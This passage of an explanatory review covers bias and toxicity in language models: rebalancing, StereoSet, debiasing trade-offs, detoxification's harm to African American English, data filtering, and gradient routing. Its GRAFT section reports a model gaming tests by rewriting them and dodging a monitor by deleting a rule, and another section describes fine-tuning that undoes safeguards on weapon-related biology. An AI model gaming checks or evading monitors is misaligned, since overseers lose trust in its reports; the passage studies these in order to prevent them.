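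$$0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} + 0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} \approx -0.16 + 0.53 = 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

For a biography of 500 tokens, this is about 0.0007 nats per token, which raises perplexity by less than 0.1%.

Post-training with a reward and a KL penalty has a solution of the same form, so a developer could also reach 50% by rewarding biographies of women, but only with exactly the right ratio of reward to penalty. Without a penalty, the reward would push the share towards 100%. Khalifa and colleagues instead calculate $\lambda$ from the target. They draw many texts from the original model, weight each by $e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$, and adjust $\lambda$ until the weighted share matches the target.

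This defines the ideal distribution but doesn't provide a model that can generate text from it, so they train one to approximate it. They draw texts from the original model, give more weight to those that the ideal distribution makes more probable, and train a copy on the weighted texts. Once the copy is closer to the ideal than the original model is, they draw texts from the copy instead.

The trained models came closer to their targets but did not reach them. After further training on Wikipedia biographies, GPT-2 wrote about women 7.4% of the time. Training it toward a target of 50% raised that share to about 36%. When Khalifa and colleagues set targets of 100% scientists and 50% women, the share of texts about science rose from about 1% to 75%, but only 29% of the texts were about women.

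Even the ideal solution would correct only the proportion the developer specifies. It multiplies the probability of every biography of a woman by the same factor, so if the original model mentions marriage more often in women's biographies, the new one will too. A model could also meet an overall target of 50% women by writing about female artists and male scientists. The developer would have to notice each of these patterns and add a constraint for it.

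### Is accurate prediction itself the bias?

One can argue that a model isn't biased if it correctly predicts that 10% of scientists' biographies are about women. On this view, the inequality is in the world, and a model that predicts 50% is wrong. A historian studying how encyclopedias have treated women would want a model that hasn't been adjusted to predict 50%.

The opposing argument is that training text represents the world poorly, and that assistants do more than predict existing text. The share of scientists' biographies that are about women depends on who was allowed to become a scientist and on whom writers thought worth a biography. When someone asks for a new story about a scientist, there is no existing text to predict, so making the scientist a man nine times out of ten wouldn't make the model more accurate, and it would add to the imbalance in the text that people read and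 later models learn from.

I think both arguments are right about different uses, and based on the arithmetic, they probably conflict less than they seem to. The rebalanced model has a higher loss, by 0.37 nats, only where the text reveals the person's gender. Once the name "Marie" has appeared, it predicts the rest of the biography exactly as the original model would. A developer can therefore choose the proportions for invented characters without making the model less accurate about real people. The arguments do conflict when the prompt itself is evidence about gender. A biography that begins "Born in 1820, the professor" is probably about a man, so a model that gave even odds would be historically inaccurate.

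### A combined score for prediction and stereotyping

Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, tried to measure both qualities at once. Their test has 16,995 items about gender, profession, race and religion. Each offers a stereotyped option, an anti-stereotyped option and a meaningless one. "Our housekeeper is", for example, might continue with "a Mexican", "an American" or "a round". The language modelling score, $lms$, is the percentage of cases in which the model gives a meaningful option a higher probability than the meaningless one. The stereotype score, $ss$, is the percentage in which it gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype. The combined score is

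$$icat = lms \times \frac{\min(ss,\ 100 - ss)}{50}$$

An ideal model would have an $lms$ of 100 and an $ss$ of 50, for a combined score of 100. A model that chose at random would get 50, and one that always preferred the stereotype would get 0.

Models that were better at language tended to stereotype more. The language modelling score rose from 83.6 for the smallest GPT-2 tested to 88.3 for the largest, but the stereotype score also rose, from 56.4 to 60.1, so the combined score fell from 73.0 to 70.5. Nadeem and colleagues call this trend "perhaps unavoidable" for models trained on text that reflects stereotypes.

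The ideal model on this test must, oddly, give "delicious" and "disgusting" equal probability in an item about the kind of food a chef made. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that some false statements remain in the data and that all the writers were American. The stereotype score also ignores the size of each preference. A model that gives the stereotype 51% and the anti-stereotype 49% in every item scores 100, the same as one that gives them 99% and 1%. Researchers still use the test, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) calls it foundational.

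### When a worse model looks less biased

A model that has become worse at language can also look less biased. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) tested five methods on several models. The table gives its results for gender bias in GPT-2, where a stereotype score closer to 50 is better.

| Method | What it does | Stereotype score | Perplexity |
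|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62.7 | 30.2 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | Trains further on text with swapped gender words | 64.0 | 35.3 |
| Dropout | Trains further with more of the network randomly switched off | 63.4 | 37.4 |
| INLP | Removes the internal directions that reveal gender to a classifier | 60.2 | 42.5 |
| Self-Debias | Suppresses words that the model favours when told to discriminate | 60.8 | 31.9 |
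| SentenceDebias | Subtracts an estimated gender direction from the internal state | 56.1 | 65.5 |

SentenceDebias reduced stereotyping most but more than doubled perplexity. Meade and colleagues point out that a model choosing at random would get a perfect stereotype score of 50, so a better score may only mean the model has become worse at language.

StereoSet's combined score should guard against this, but it doesn't do so very well. SentenceDebias reduced the language modelling score only from 91.0 to 87.4, because recognising a meaningless option is easy. Putting these figures into the formula gives about 77 for the debiased model and 68 for the original, even though the debiased model predicts ordinary text far worse. (This is a rough comparison, since the language modelling scores cover all four subjects and the stereotype scores only gender.)

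Self-Debias was the most reliable method. It reduced GPT-2's stereotype scores for gender, race and religion and raised perplexity by only 6%. Like DExperts, it works only during text generation and does not change the model's weights.

Results for biases other than gender were less consistent, partly because the tests were small. CrowS-Pairs, a collection of paired sentences, has only 105 pairs about religion. On these, SentenceDebias moved GPT-2's score from 62.9 to 35.2, which is slightly further from the unbiased score of 50, but in the opposite direction. Meade and colleagues also warn that these tests can reveal bias but can't show that a model is free of it.

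There is little reason to expect politeness alone to remove a model's stereotypes. InstructGPT, for example, wrote fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased on paired-sentence tests.

### How detoxification can harm the groups it should protect

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested whether detoxified models still worked well on text by and about minorities. They detoxified GPT-2 medium in four ways:

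- They trained it further on non-toxic comments.
- They steered it with PPLM.
- They used GeDi, which combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on labelled comments.
- They had the model write ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier scored as least toxic.

They then measured perplexity on tweets. Some were in African American English (AAE), a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and others expressed the same meanings in what the researchers call White-Aligned English. Another 1,000 harmless tweets contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They left the output filter out of this test because it doesn't change the model's probabilities.

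All three remaining methods greatly increased perplexity on toxic tweets, as intended. They also increased it on harmless tweets, and did so much more for tweets that were in AAE or mentioned minorities. PPLM, for example, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

Stronger detoxification widened the perplexity gap between AAE and White-Aligned English for every method that Xu and colleagues measured at different strengths. Ordinary GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on White-Aligned English. With GeDi at a very strong setting, it was almost 400 times as high. That figure is a poor guide to moderate use, because GeDi's default strength produced nearly infinite perplexities, and the researchers used a much weaker setting in their main comparison.

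Crowdworkers noticed a difference too when they compared continuations from the detoxified models with ordinary GPT-2's for 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but writing quality was consistently lower after prompts in AAE. The largest drop was in staying on topic. After one AAE prompt, the GeDi model wrote "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". A hundred prompts is a small sample, and some of the general loss of quality probably came from training on news comments and testing on tweets. That mismatch alone wouldn't explain why the loss was larger for AAE, although AAE tweets may differ more from the comments.

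Xu and colleagues blame errors in the toxicity labels, drawing on 2019 work by Sap and colleagues. Crowdworkers who aren't familiar with AAE often mistake harmless sentences for toxic ones. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity.

Because toxic comments are rare, most comments that name a group can be harmless even if the name is ten times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. But a method that corrects each token's probability may still make the name much less likely. If the toxic model in DExperts gives the name ten times the probability that the non-toxic model does, the usual strength of 2 divides the name's relative probability by 100, and a strength of 3 would divide it by 1,000.

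Xu and colleagues expect the same problem with prompts and with models trained on labelled text, since the labels cause it, whichever method is used. They argue that AAE speakers might have to switch dialects for a detoxified system to work well for them. They also mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### Deleting toxic sentences can still reduce stereotypes

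In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tested directly whether toxic training text makes a model more biased. They trained small models to fill in missing words, rather than predict the next one, on about 100 million words of text, roughly as many as a 13-year-old may have encountered. Training one model took about 30 hours on a single chip, compared with more than 500 for BERT, an older model of the same kind. The short training time let them retrain from scratch for each change to the data.

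Classifiers labelled 3.4% of the sentences in the data as toxic or hateful, and the researchers tried three changes:

1. They deleted the toxic sentences. Bias fell substantially and general ability fell slightly.
2. They deleted the same number of harmless sentences. General ability fell by about as much, but bias fell less.
3. They had a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely. General ability rose slightly and bias fell surprisingly little.

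Across nine existing small models, general ability and bias had a correlation of 0.83, so damaging a model in any way might make it look less biased. Deleting harmless sentences controls for this, and the result shows that the loss of ability doesn't explain the whole reduction in bias. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that rewriting worked poorly because the large model added its own biases to the text. The rewrites may also have kept the originals' prejudiced claims.

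Changing the proportions of male and female words in the training data also reduced bias. The original data had twice as many male words as female ones. When the researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, bias fell clearly, whereas duplicating random sentences reduced it only slightly. This kind of swapping had failed for GPT-2 in Meade and colleagues' survey, possibly because the swapped text came after pretraining, though the models also differed in other ways.

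These results are compatible with Xu and colleagues' because the two studies measured different things, and the same filter can improve one while harming the other. Trhlik and colleagues averaged scores from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which test whether a model prefers a stereotype to its opposite. Xu and colleagues tested how well a model predicts and continues text by or about minorities.

Filtering toxic sentences out of training data should reduce the hostile associations a model learns about a minority, but it also leaves less text from which to learn about that group. For example, if 300 of 1,000 sentences mentioning the group are toxic, a filter that catches 90% of the toxic sentences and wrongly removes 20% of the harmless ones leaves 30 toxic and 560 harmless. The toxic share falls from 30% to 5%, but the total number of sentences also falls by 41%. When Welbl and colleagues filtered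 training data, they found signs of this problem, as the loss rose most on text by and about marginalised groups.

Neither study measured both effects in the same model, so this explanation is still a guess. Trhlik and colleagues used general tests that covered grammar and basic world knowledge, not dialects. They also warn that promising results from their small models need to be checked on larger ones.

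### Which groups do filters flag?

Whether filtering harms a group depends partly on what the filters remove. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails on web sentences that mentioned gender or a region of the world. Guardrails are models that check a finished system's inputs and outputs. The table gives the percentage that each system flagged among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged.

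| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| List of slurs | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

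The word list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people and women much more often. The Dolma classifier's flagging rate hardly differed by gender, so a developer can avoid much of this imbalance by choosing a different filter. The study didn't test that classifier on AAE, where it might still do badly.

Stranisci and colleagues describe these differences as the erasure of marginalised groups, but the figures don't quite establish that. They cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they show which system flagged each sentence, not whether an ordinary sentence about a woman is more likely to be flagged than one about a man. The sentences may also differ in content. The word list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central America, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%. These rates are so high that I suspect many of the sentences came from similar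 pages, perhaps sexual advertisements.

The human judgments are better evidence of mistakes. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. For example, they would have kept a sentence about how badly people in the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang about sex. These percentages don't apply to all flagged text, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The two students also sometimes disagreed.

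### Prejudice that a polite model still has

Even a model that says only nice things about a group may treat its members worse. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested models for racial prejudice without mentioning race. *Nature* published the study that August as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. The study gave 12 models, including versions of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, pairs of texts in African American English (AAE) and standard American English. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner began "I am so happy". The researchers then compared how strongly each model associated various adjectives with the two speakers.

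The five adjectives GPT-4 most strongly associated with speakers of African American English (AAE) were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked it directly about African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Psychologists have run similar adjective tests on Americans since 1933. The models' associations with the dialect were more negative than the results of any of those tests, while most of their direct descriptions of African Americans were more positive than any of those results.

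Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models to make hypothetical decisions about people based only on how they spoke. The models gave AAE speakers less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. Real employers and courts have much more information than a few lines of text, so the size of these effects may not carry over to real decisions. But a difference in dialect doesn't justify treating speakers differently when the two texts mean the same thing.

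Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a general bias against non-standard English nor a general bias against all dialects was enough to explain the prejudice. Individual features of AAE, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to produce the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features produced stronger ones.

Neither larger models nor training on human feedback solved the problem. The models trained on human feedback had the largest gap between what they said about African Americans and how they judged the dialect. One would expect this if raters mark down openly racist answers but miss a slightly harsher judgment of one speaker, because noticing it requires seeing the model's answers to both versions of the same text.

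*Aligned but Blind* (2025), which shares an author with the dialect study, found a similar split using the words "black" and "white". Post-training made a model agree less with openly racist statements. But when the researchers had it match the two words with pleasant and unpleasant ideas, it linked "black" with the unpleasant ones 91.4% of the time, up from 64.1% before post-training. An unbiased model would do so about half the time. The rate was 38.5% when the prompts contained names associated with race. The researchers concluded that the model was treating "black" and "white" as colours unless something in the prompt pointed to race.

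That conclusion makes the 91.4% harder to interpret, because English has many phrases, such as "black mark", that use the colour to mean something bad. Some of the increase may therefore have little to do with race. The dialect study doesn't have this problem, but its newest model, GPT-4, is now several generations old. The study is good evidence that post-training can hide a prejudice without removing it, but much weaker evidence about how today's assistants treat people who write in AAE.

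## Can an unwanted ability be kept out of a model, or confined to a part that can be removed?

Developers can keep specialised knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data, and the model then needs a lot of further training to acquire it. They can also train a model so that most of the knowledge collects in a small part of the network, and then delete that part. Researchers have shown this with biology, medicine and Spanish. These methods are less likely to work for toxicity, because a model that can write ordinary English has very little left to learn before it can write an insult.

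### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out biology text that might help someone make a weapon. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on such subjects, and flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their strong filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining data. A weaker version used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training, and kept about half of them. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training.

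The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on it by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, where guessing gives 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models 34% to 35%. When the models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The model with the weaker filter scored one point lower than the unfiltered one on MMLU, which includes some biology, and slightly higher on three other general tests.

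The filtered models also resisted relearning the forbidden biology through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of it, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one such safeguard, scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful subjects. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text, but the same fine-tuning had no such effect on the filtered models.

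The attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so the need for computing power would not stop a determined attacker, but the need for data might. The WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect text on real weapons to be harder to collect.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered questions about a relevant paper well when its abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The researchers also added documents full of false biology to the training data, but found no convincing benefit beyond that of filtering.

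### Removing tokens instead of documents

An article about indoor farming may contain a single clause about salmonella. A document filter has to keep the clause or lose the article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing only the relevant tokens. They chose medicine as the forget domain, the material a model should be bad at, and wanted to preserve everything else, including biology. They labelled the tokens in three steps:

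1. They ran sample texts through Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and used a sparse autoencoder to find 600 internal features related to medicine.
2. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and stood next to a medical token. The second rule is meant to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter".
3. They trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and used it on the full dataset.

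They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared document filtering, loss masking (which Wang and colleagues used on toxic Reddit posts) and token removal. Token removal masks the loss and also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect as an effective compute slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

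Here $C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the compute used to train the filtered model, and $C_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

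A 7,000-fold slowdown sounds more dramatic than the change in loss behind it, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11%, a 30-fold slowdown means the loss is 19% higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown means it is 56% higher. The exact number is also uncertain. Rathi and Radford describe their models as spanning about two orders of magnitude in compute, so a ratio of 7,000 presumably relies on extending the trend for ordinary models below the smallest one they trained.

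Other tests also showed a large loss of ability. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The models with token filtering answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the ordinary model, and one answer called bone cysts "a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on subjects further from medicine. In a separate comparison, the researchers varied each filter's strictness so that it removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medical text, models with token filtering were better at biology than models with document filtering.

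Loss masking, which keeps medical text in the training data without training the model to predict it, left models easier to retrain than token removal did. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until they matched the ordinary model. They compared the results with RMU, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's internal activity on a chosen subject close to random. For the largest models, document filtering required 1.5 times as much fine-tuning text as RMU, loss masking 3 times and token removal 13 times. A developer who masks the loss on toxic text so that the model can recognise it should probably expect a similar trade-off.

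#### Wrong labels and refusals

Filtering is sensitive to labelling mistakes. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and filtering became much less effective when Rathi and Radford randomly flipped a small additional share of labels. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold to remove more text. Large enough models could still learn most other subjects from what remained, but stricter filters made performance on those subjects somewhat worse at every model size.

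A model without medical knowledge can still be trained to refuse medical questions, but how well this works depends on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. Loss masking gave slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

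The researchers think token removal helps because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. As evidence, they found that simple classifiers using the filtered models' internal activity could separate medical from non-medical text nearly as well as with the ordinary model, but did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train a filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but would have trouble getting it to refuse only those about one branch of medicine.

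### Routing what a model learns

Filtering leaves the developer with a model that lacks the knowledge for everyone, including doctors. It also fails on whatever text the classifier misses. Gradient routing deals with both problems by training on all the text while limiting which weights each piece of text can change. In ordinary training, a text $x$ changes each weight $\theta_i$ in proportion to the gradient of the loss. Routing multiplies that change by a mask:

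$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\, m_i(x)\, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. The mask $m_i(x)$ is 1 if the text may change the weight and 0 if it may not. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method in a slightly different form, with masks that act on the gradients as they travel back through the network. Their algorithm for removing an ability has three steps:

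1. Expand. Add new neurons to some of the network's layers.
2. Route. Train the whole model from scratch, but on selected tokens of the forget domain, reduce or even reverse the learning in the original neurons of those layers. The new neurons learn from those tokens as usual.
3. Ablate. Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on other text to repair the damage.

One test of routing used a model with 28 million parameters and a collection of simple children's stories. The aim was to remove the model's ability to predict stories that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland. When only some of these stories were labelled, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, because the filtered model still learned from the unlabelled ones. But the routed model became worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

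Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to absorption. Once the new neurons have learned something useful from the labelled text, they also help to predict similar unlabelled text. This reduces the prediction error on that text, so the rest of the network has less to learn from it. In another experiment, they routed the token "California" to one number in a model's internal state. The tokens "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" became associated with the same number, although the researchers had not routed them.

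The method was less precise on a larger model. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to viruses, such as "genome" and "vaccine", to a small part of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting that part raised the loss by 1.69 on papers about dangerous biology, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The effect looked selective only after they trained the model on more web text and then on two of the biology papers. Its loss was then 0.18 above the original on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. These differences are small, but most of the increase on biology remained when they left the 20 routed words out of the loss measurement.

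### Why unlabelled text still reaches the right part

In practice, labeling errors seriously weaken filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier in Deep Ignorance flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The paper's method, SGTM, sets aside a small part of every layer for the domain to be forgotten and treats text differently according to how sure the developer is that it belongs to that domain.

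| Training text | Dedicated part | Rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly in the forget domain | Learns | Helps to predict, but does not learn |
| Clearly outside it | Switched off | Learns |
| Uncertain | Learns | Learns |

Switching off the dedicated part for some of the other text teaches the network to work without it, so deleting it later does less damage. SGTM also calculates all the gradients normally, then discards the unwanted ones. The original method blocked gradients partway through the network, which disturbed other weights and still let through some of the learning it was meant to block.

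Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters that they had trained on stories in English and Spanish. To imitate a poor classifier, they left some of the Spanish unlabelled. When 20% was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without any restriction. After they deleted the dedicated part, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1% of the learning had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the models tested had only 8 million to 64 million parameters.

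To see why so little leaked, Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly new stories would change each part of a trained model with all restrictions lifted. Spanish stories would change the dedicated part much more than English ones would, as expected from absorption. But the two languages would change the rest of the network by similar amounts, so the size of the changes can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that the direction of the changes also matters.

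They then tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The labelling errors here were real, since many articles on other subjects contain some biology. SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filtering out all biology articles or using a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. It preserved more knowledge of those other subjects than the strict filter. The loss of general knowledge was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute.

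The model also needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology to catch up with an ordinary model. The strictly filtered model needed the same amount, while a model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. Some of the model's resistance to relearning may come from its slightly lower general ability. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model whose training they had stopped early, at the same general loss, and the two recovered biology at a similar rate in the later stages.

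### Several removable parts in one model

A company might want to give a virology laboratory a model that knows virology, and everyone else one that doesn't. Filtering would mean training two models. With GRAM, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, get both from one training run. Every layer has a large core and several small modules, one for each restricted subject, and its output is

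$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_i$ is the core or a module and $m_i$ is 1 if it is switched on and 0 if not. The core is always on. When the model reads virology, it uses the core and the virology module. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only part of the time (half the time in the main experiment). When the model reads general text, the program sometimes switches on a random module, so that the core works well with or without it.

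The models in the main experiment had 800 million parameters. The training data contained 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five models trained separately on filtered data, one with none of the special subjects and four with one each. GRAM performed close to all five on the retained and removed subjects, using a fifth of their combined training compute. It also allowed combinations of modules that the researchers had never trained. With all four modules on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone.

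An older technique did about as well in this experiment. It trains a model on filtered text, freezes it, and then adds a small adapter for each subject. The adapters worked less well in combination, and they depend on good labels. GRAM's advantage was clearest when the researchers removed half of the labels. They measured performance by compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. On the removed subjects, where a lower ratio is better, GRAM scored 0.60, while filtering and the adapters both scored 0.85 because both methods treated unlabelled virology as general text. However, the labels were removed at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, and nobody has tested GRAM under those conditions.

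Roland and colleagues repeated the fully labelled comparison with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, those lacking a subject fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on that subject, and a fixed amount of fine-tuning restored less of the missing ability. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, although the researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

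These comparisons are all relative to unfiltered models. In a summary of the work, Roland and colleagues point out that in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. That matters for weapons, where the danger depends on what a model can help someone do. GRAM is also still a research method. Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not used it in its production models, and it is unclear whether the separation would last through post-training.

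### Routing a behaviour instead of a subject

All these experiments removed knowledge. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used routing against a habit, which is closer to the problem of toxicity. The habit was reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to earn reward without doing the task.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, had to combine given numbers into a sum that reached a target. It returned both a solution and the program that would test it, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. An automatic monitor detected when the model replaced the test with one that always passed, but missed subtler changes. When training penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model learned instead to delete the rule that each number could be used only once, and did so in about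 26% of its attempts.

Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and adds two small sets of neurons to the model, one of them disposable. Attempts that the monitor flags change only the disposable set, and all other attempts change both. The model also trains on a different programming task with the disposable set switched off. During training, the full model cheated in up to 38% of its attempts. After the researchers deleted the disposable set, the model hardly cheated. On a version where cheating was impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they trained both sets on everything and deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so limiting flagged attempts to the disposable set clearly mattered.

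The disposable neurons may have helped partly by keeping the model from exploring other cheats. The model already earned its reward from the obvious cheat, and subtler ones never became common. That explanation wouldn't apply to pretraining, where the text is fixed in advance.

In a second experiment, which did use fixed text, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of programming work. Half of the records contained cheating, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. The finished model never cheated when explicitly told to, while the model before fine-tuning and one trained only on honest examples each cheated about 30% of the time. Without that instruction, cheating rates were low for most methods, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The experiment used only 99 test tasks and one training run per method.

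The researchers call their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory tests, the changes to the two sets of neurons separated less clearly than Shilov and colleagues had found. GRAFT can also fail completely if the full model cheats so often that it stops producing honest attempts to train on.

### Would it work for toxic text?

No published experiment appears to have used gradient routing on toxic text. In the closest work, researchers look for the parts of a finished model that produce toxic text. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that reversing the output of 8 to 32 selected attention heads made Mistral's writing less toxic, while reversing random heads tended to leave toxicity unchanged or increase it. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) describes a method that finds the internal directions most responsible for toxic tokens and subtracts them as the model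 writes. Both methods have to find toxicity wherever ordinary training left it, and Yang and colleagues' work on preference training suggests it is spread across a great many neurons. Gradient routing could in principle collect more of it in one place from the start of training.

The main reason for doubt is that toxic text mostly consists of ordinary words used with hostility. "They should all be killed" contains no word that a developer could remove from the training data. Medicine, by contrast, has thousands of words that rarely appear elsewhere, so a model that has never seen "catheter" in context cannot use it properly. Rathi and Radford use this difference to reconcile their refusal results with the findings of Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues that models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text were worse at recognising it. A model with no medical training can detect medical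 text by its unfamiliar words, but a model with no toxic training lacks that signal because it has seen nearly all the words of toxic text in harmless sentences.

In routing experiments before the work on virology, Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and removed individual topics, including stories about deadlines. Even the model that had never read a story about a deadline had a compute ratio of 0.65 on those stories, meaning that it predicted them as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through training. This suggests that most of what a model needs to predict such a story can be learned from other stories. The models were tiny and the measure differs from Rathi and Radford's, but abuse is probably more like deadlines than like medicine in how much a model can learn about it from other text.

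O'Brien and colleagues attacked two models with 1.7 billion parameters that Maini and colleagues had trained, one on ordinary data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the other to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of documents, but not against propensities such as toxicity, which don't depend on such knowledge. They counted useful answers to harmful requests, not insults, and they warn that the result may not hold for larger models.

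The ability to write toxic text would also be easier to restore to a filtered model than knowledge of dangerous viruses, because anyone can collect millions of abusive comments from the web, while teaching a model about viruses requires expert text.

For toxicity, routing would still have some advantages over filtering. A company could keep the toxic module in a model that moderates comments and delete it from the one that talks to the public, which would avoid the usual choice between a model that recognises abuse and one that can't write it. Absorption might also capture implied hate that a classifier misses, if the network represents it similarly to open hate. GRAFT suggests that routing could be useful in post-training too. Toxicity classifiers have blind spots much like those of Ward and colleagues' monitor, and penalising only the insults they catch may teach a model to write the kind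 they miss. Routing flagged replies to removable neurons could avoid that, although the base model would keep whatever ability it already had.

Absorption could also do harm. Routing "California" drew in other states, and routing sentences that a classifier flags as toxic might draw in harmless text about the groups those sentences attack. Deleting the module would then remove some of what the model had learned about gay people or Muslims along with the abuse. Anyone who tries this should therefore measure the loss separately on text by and about those groups.

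## Why does training a model on one thing change others?

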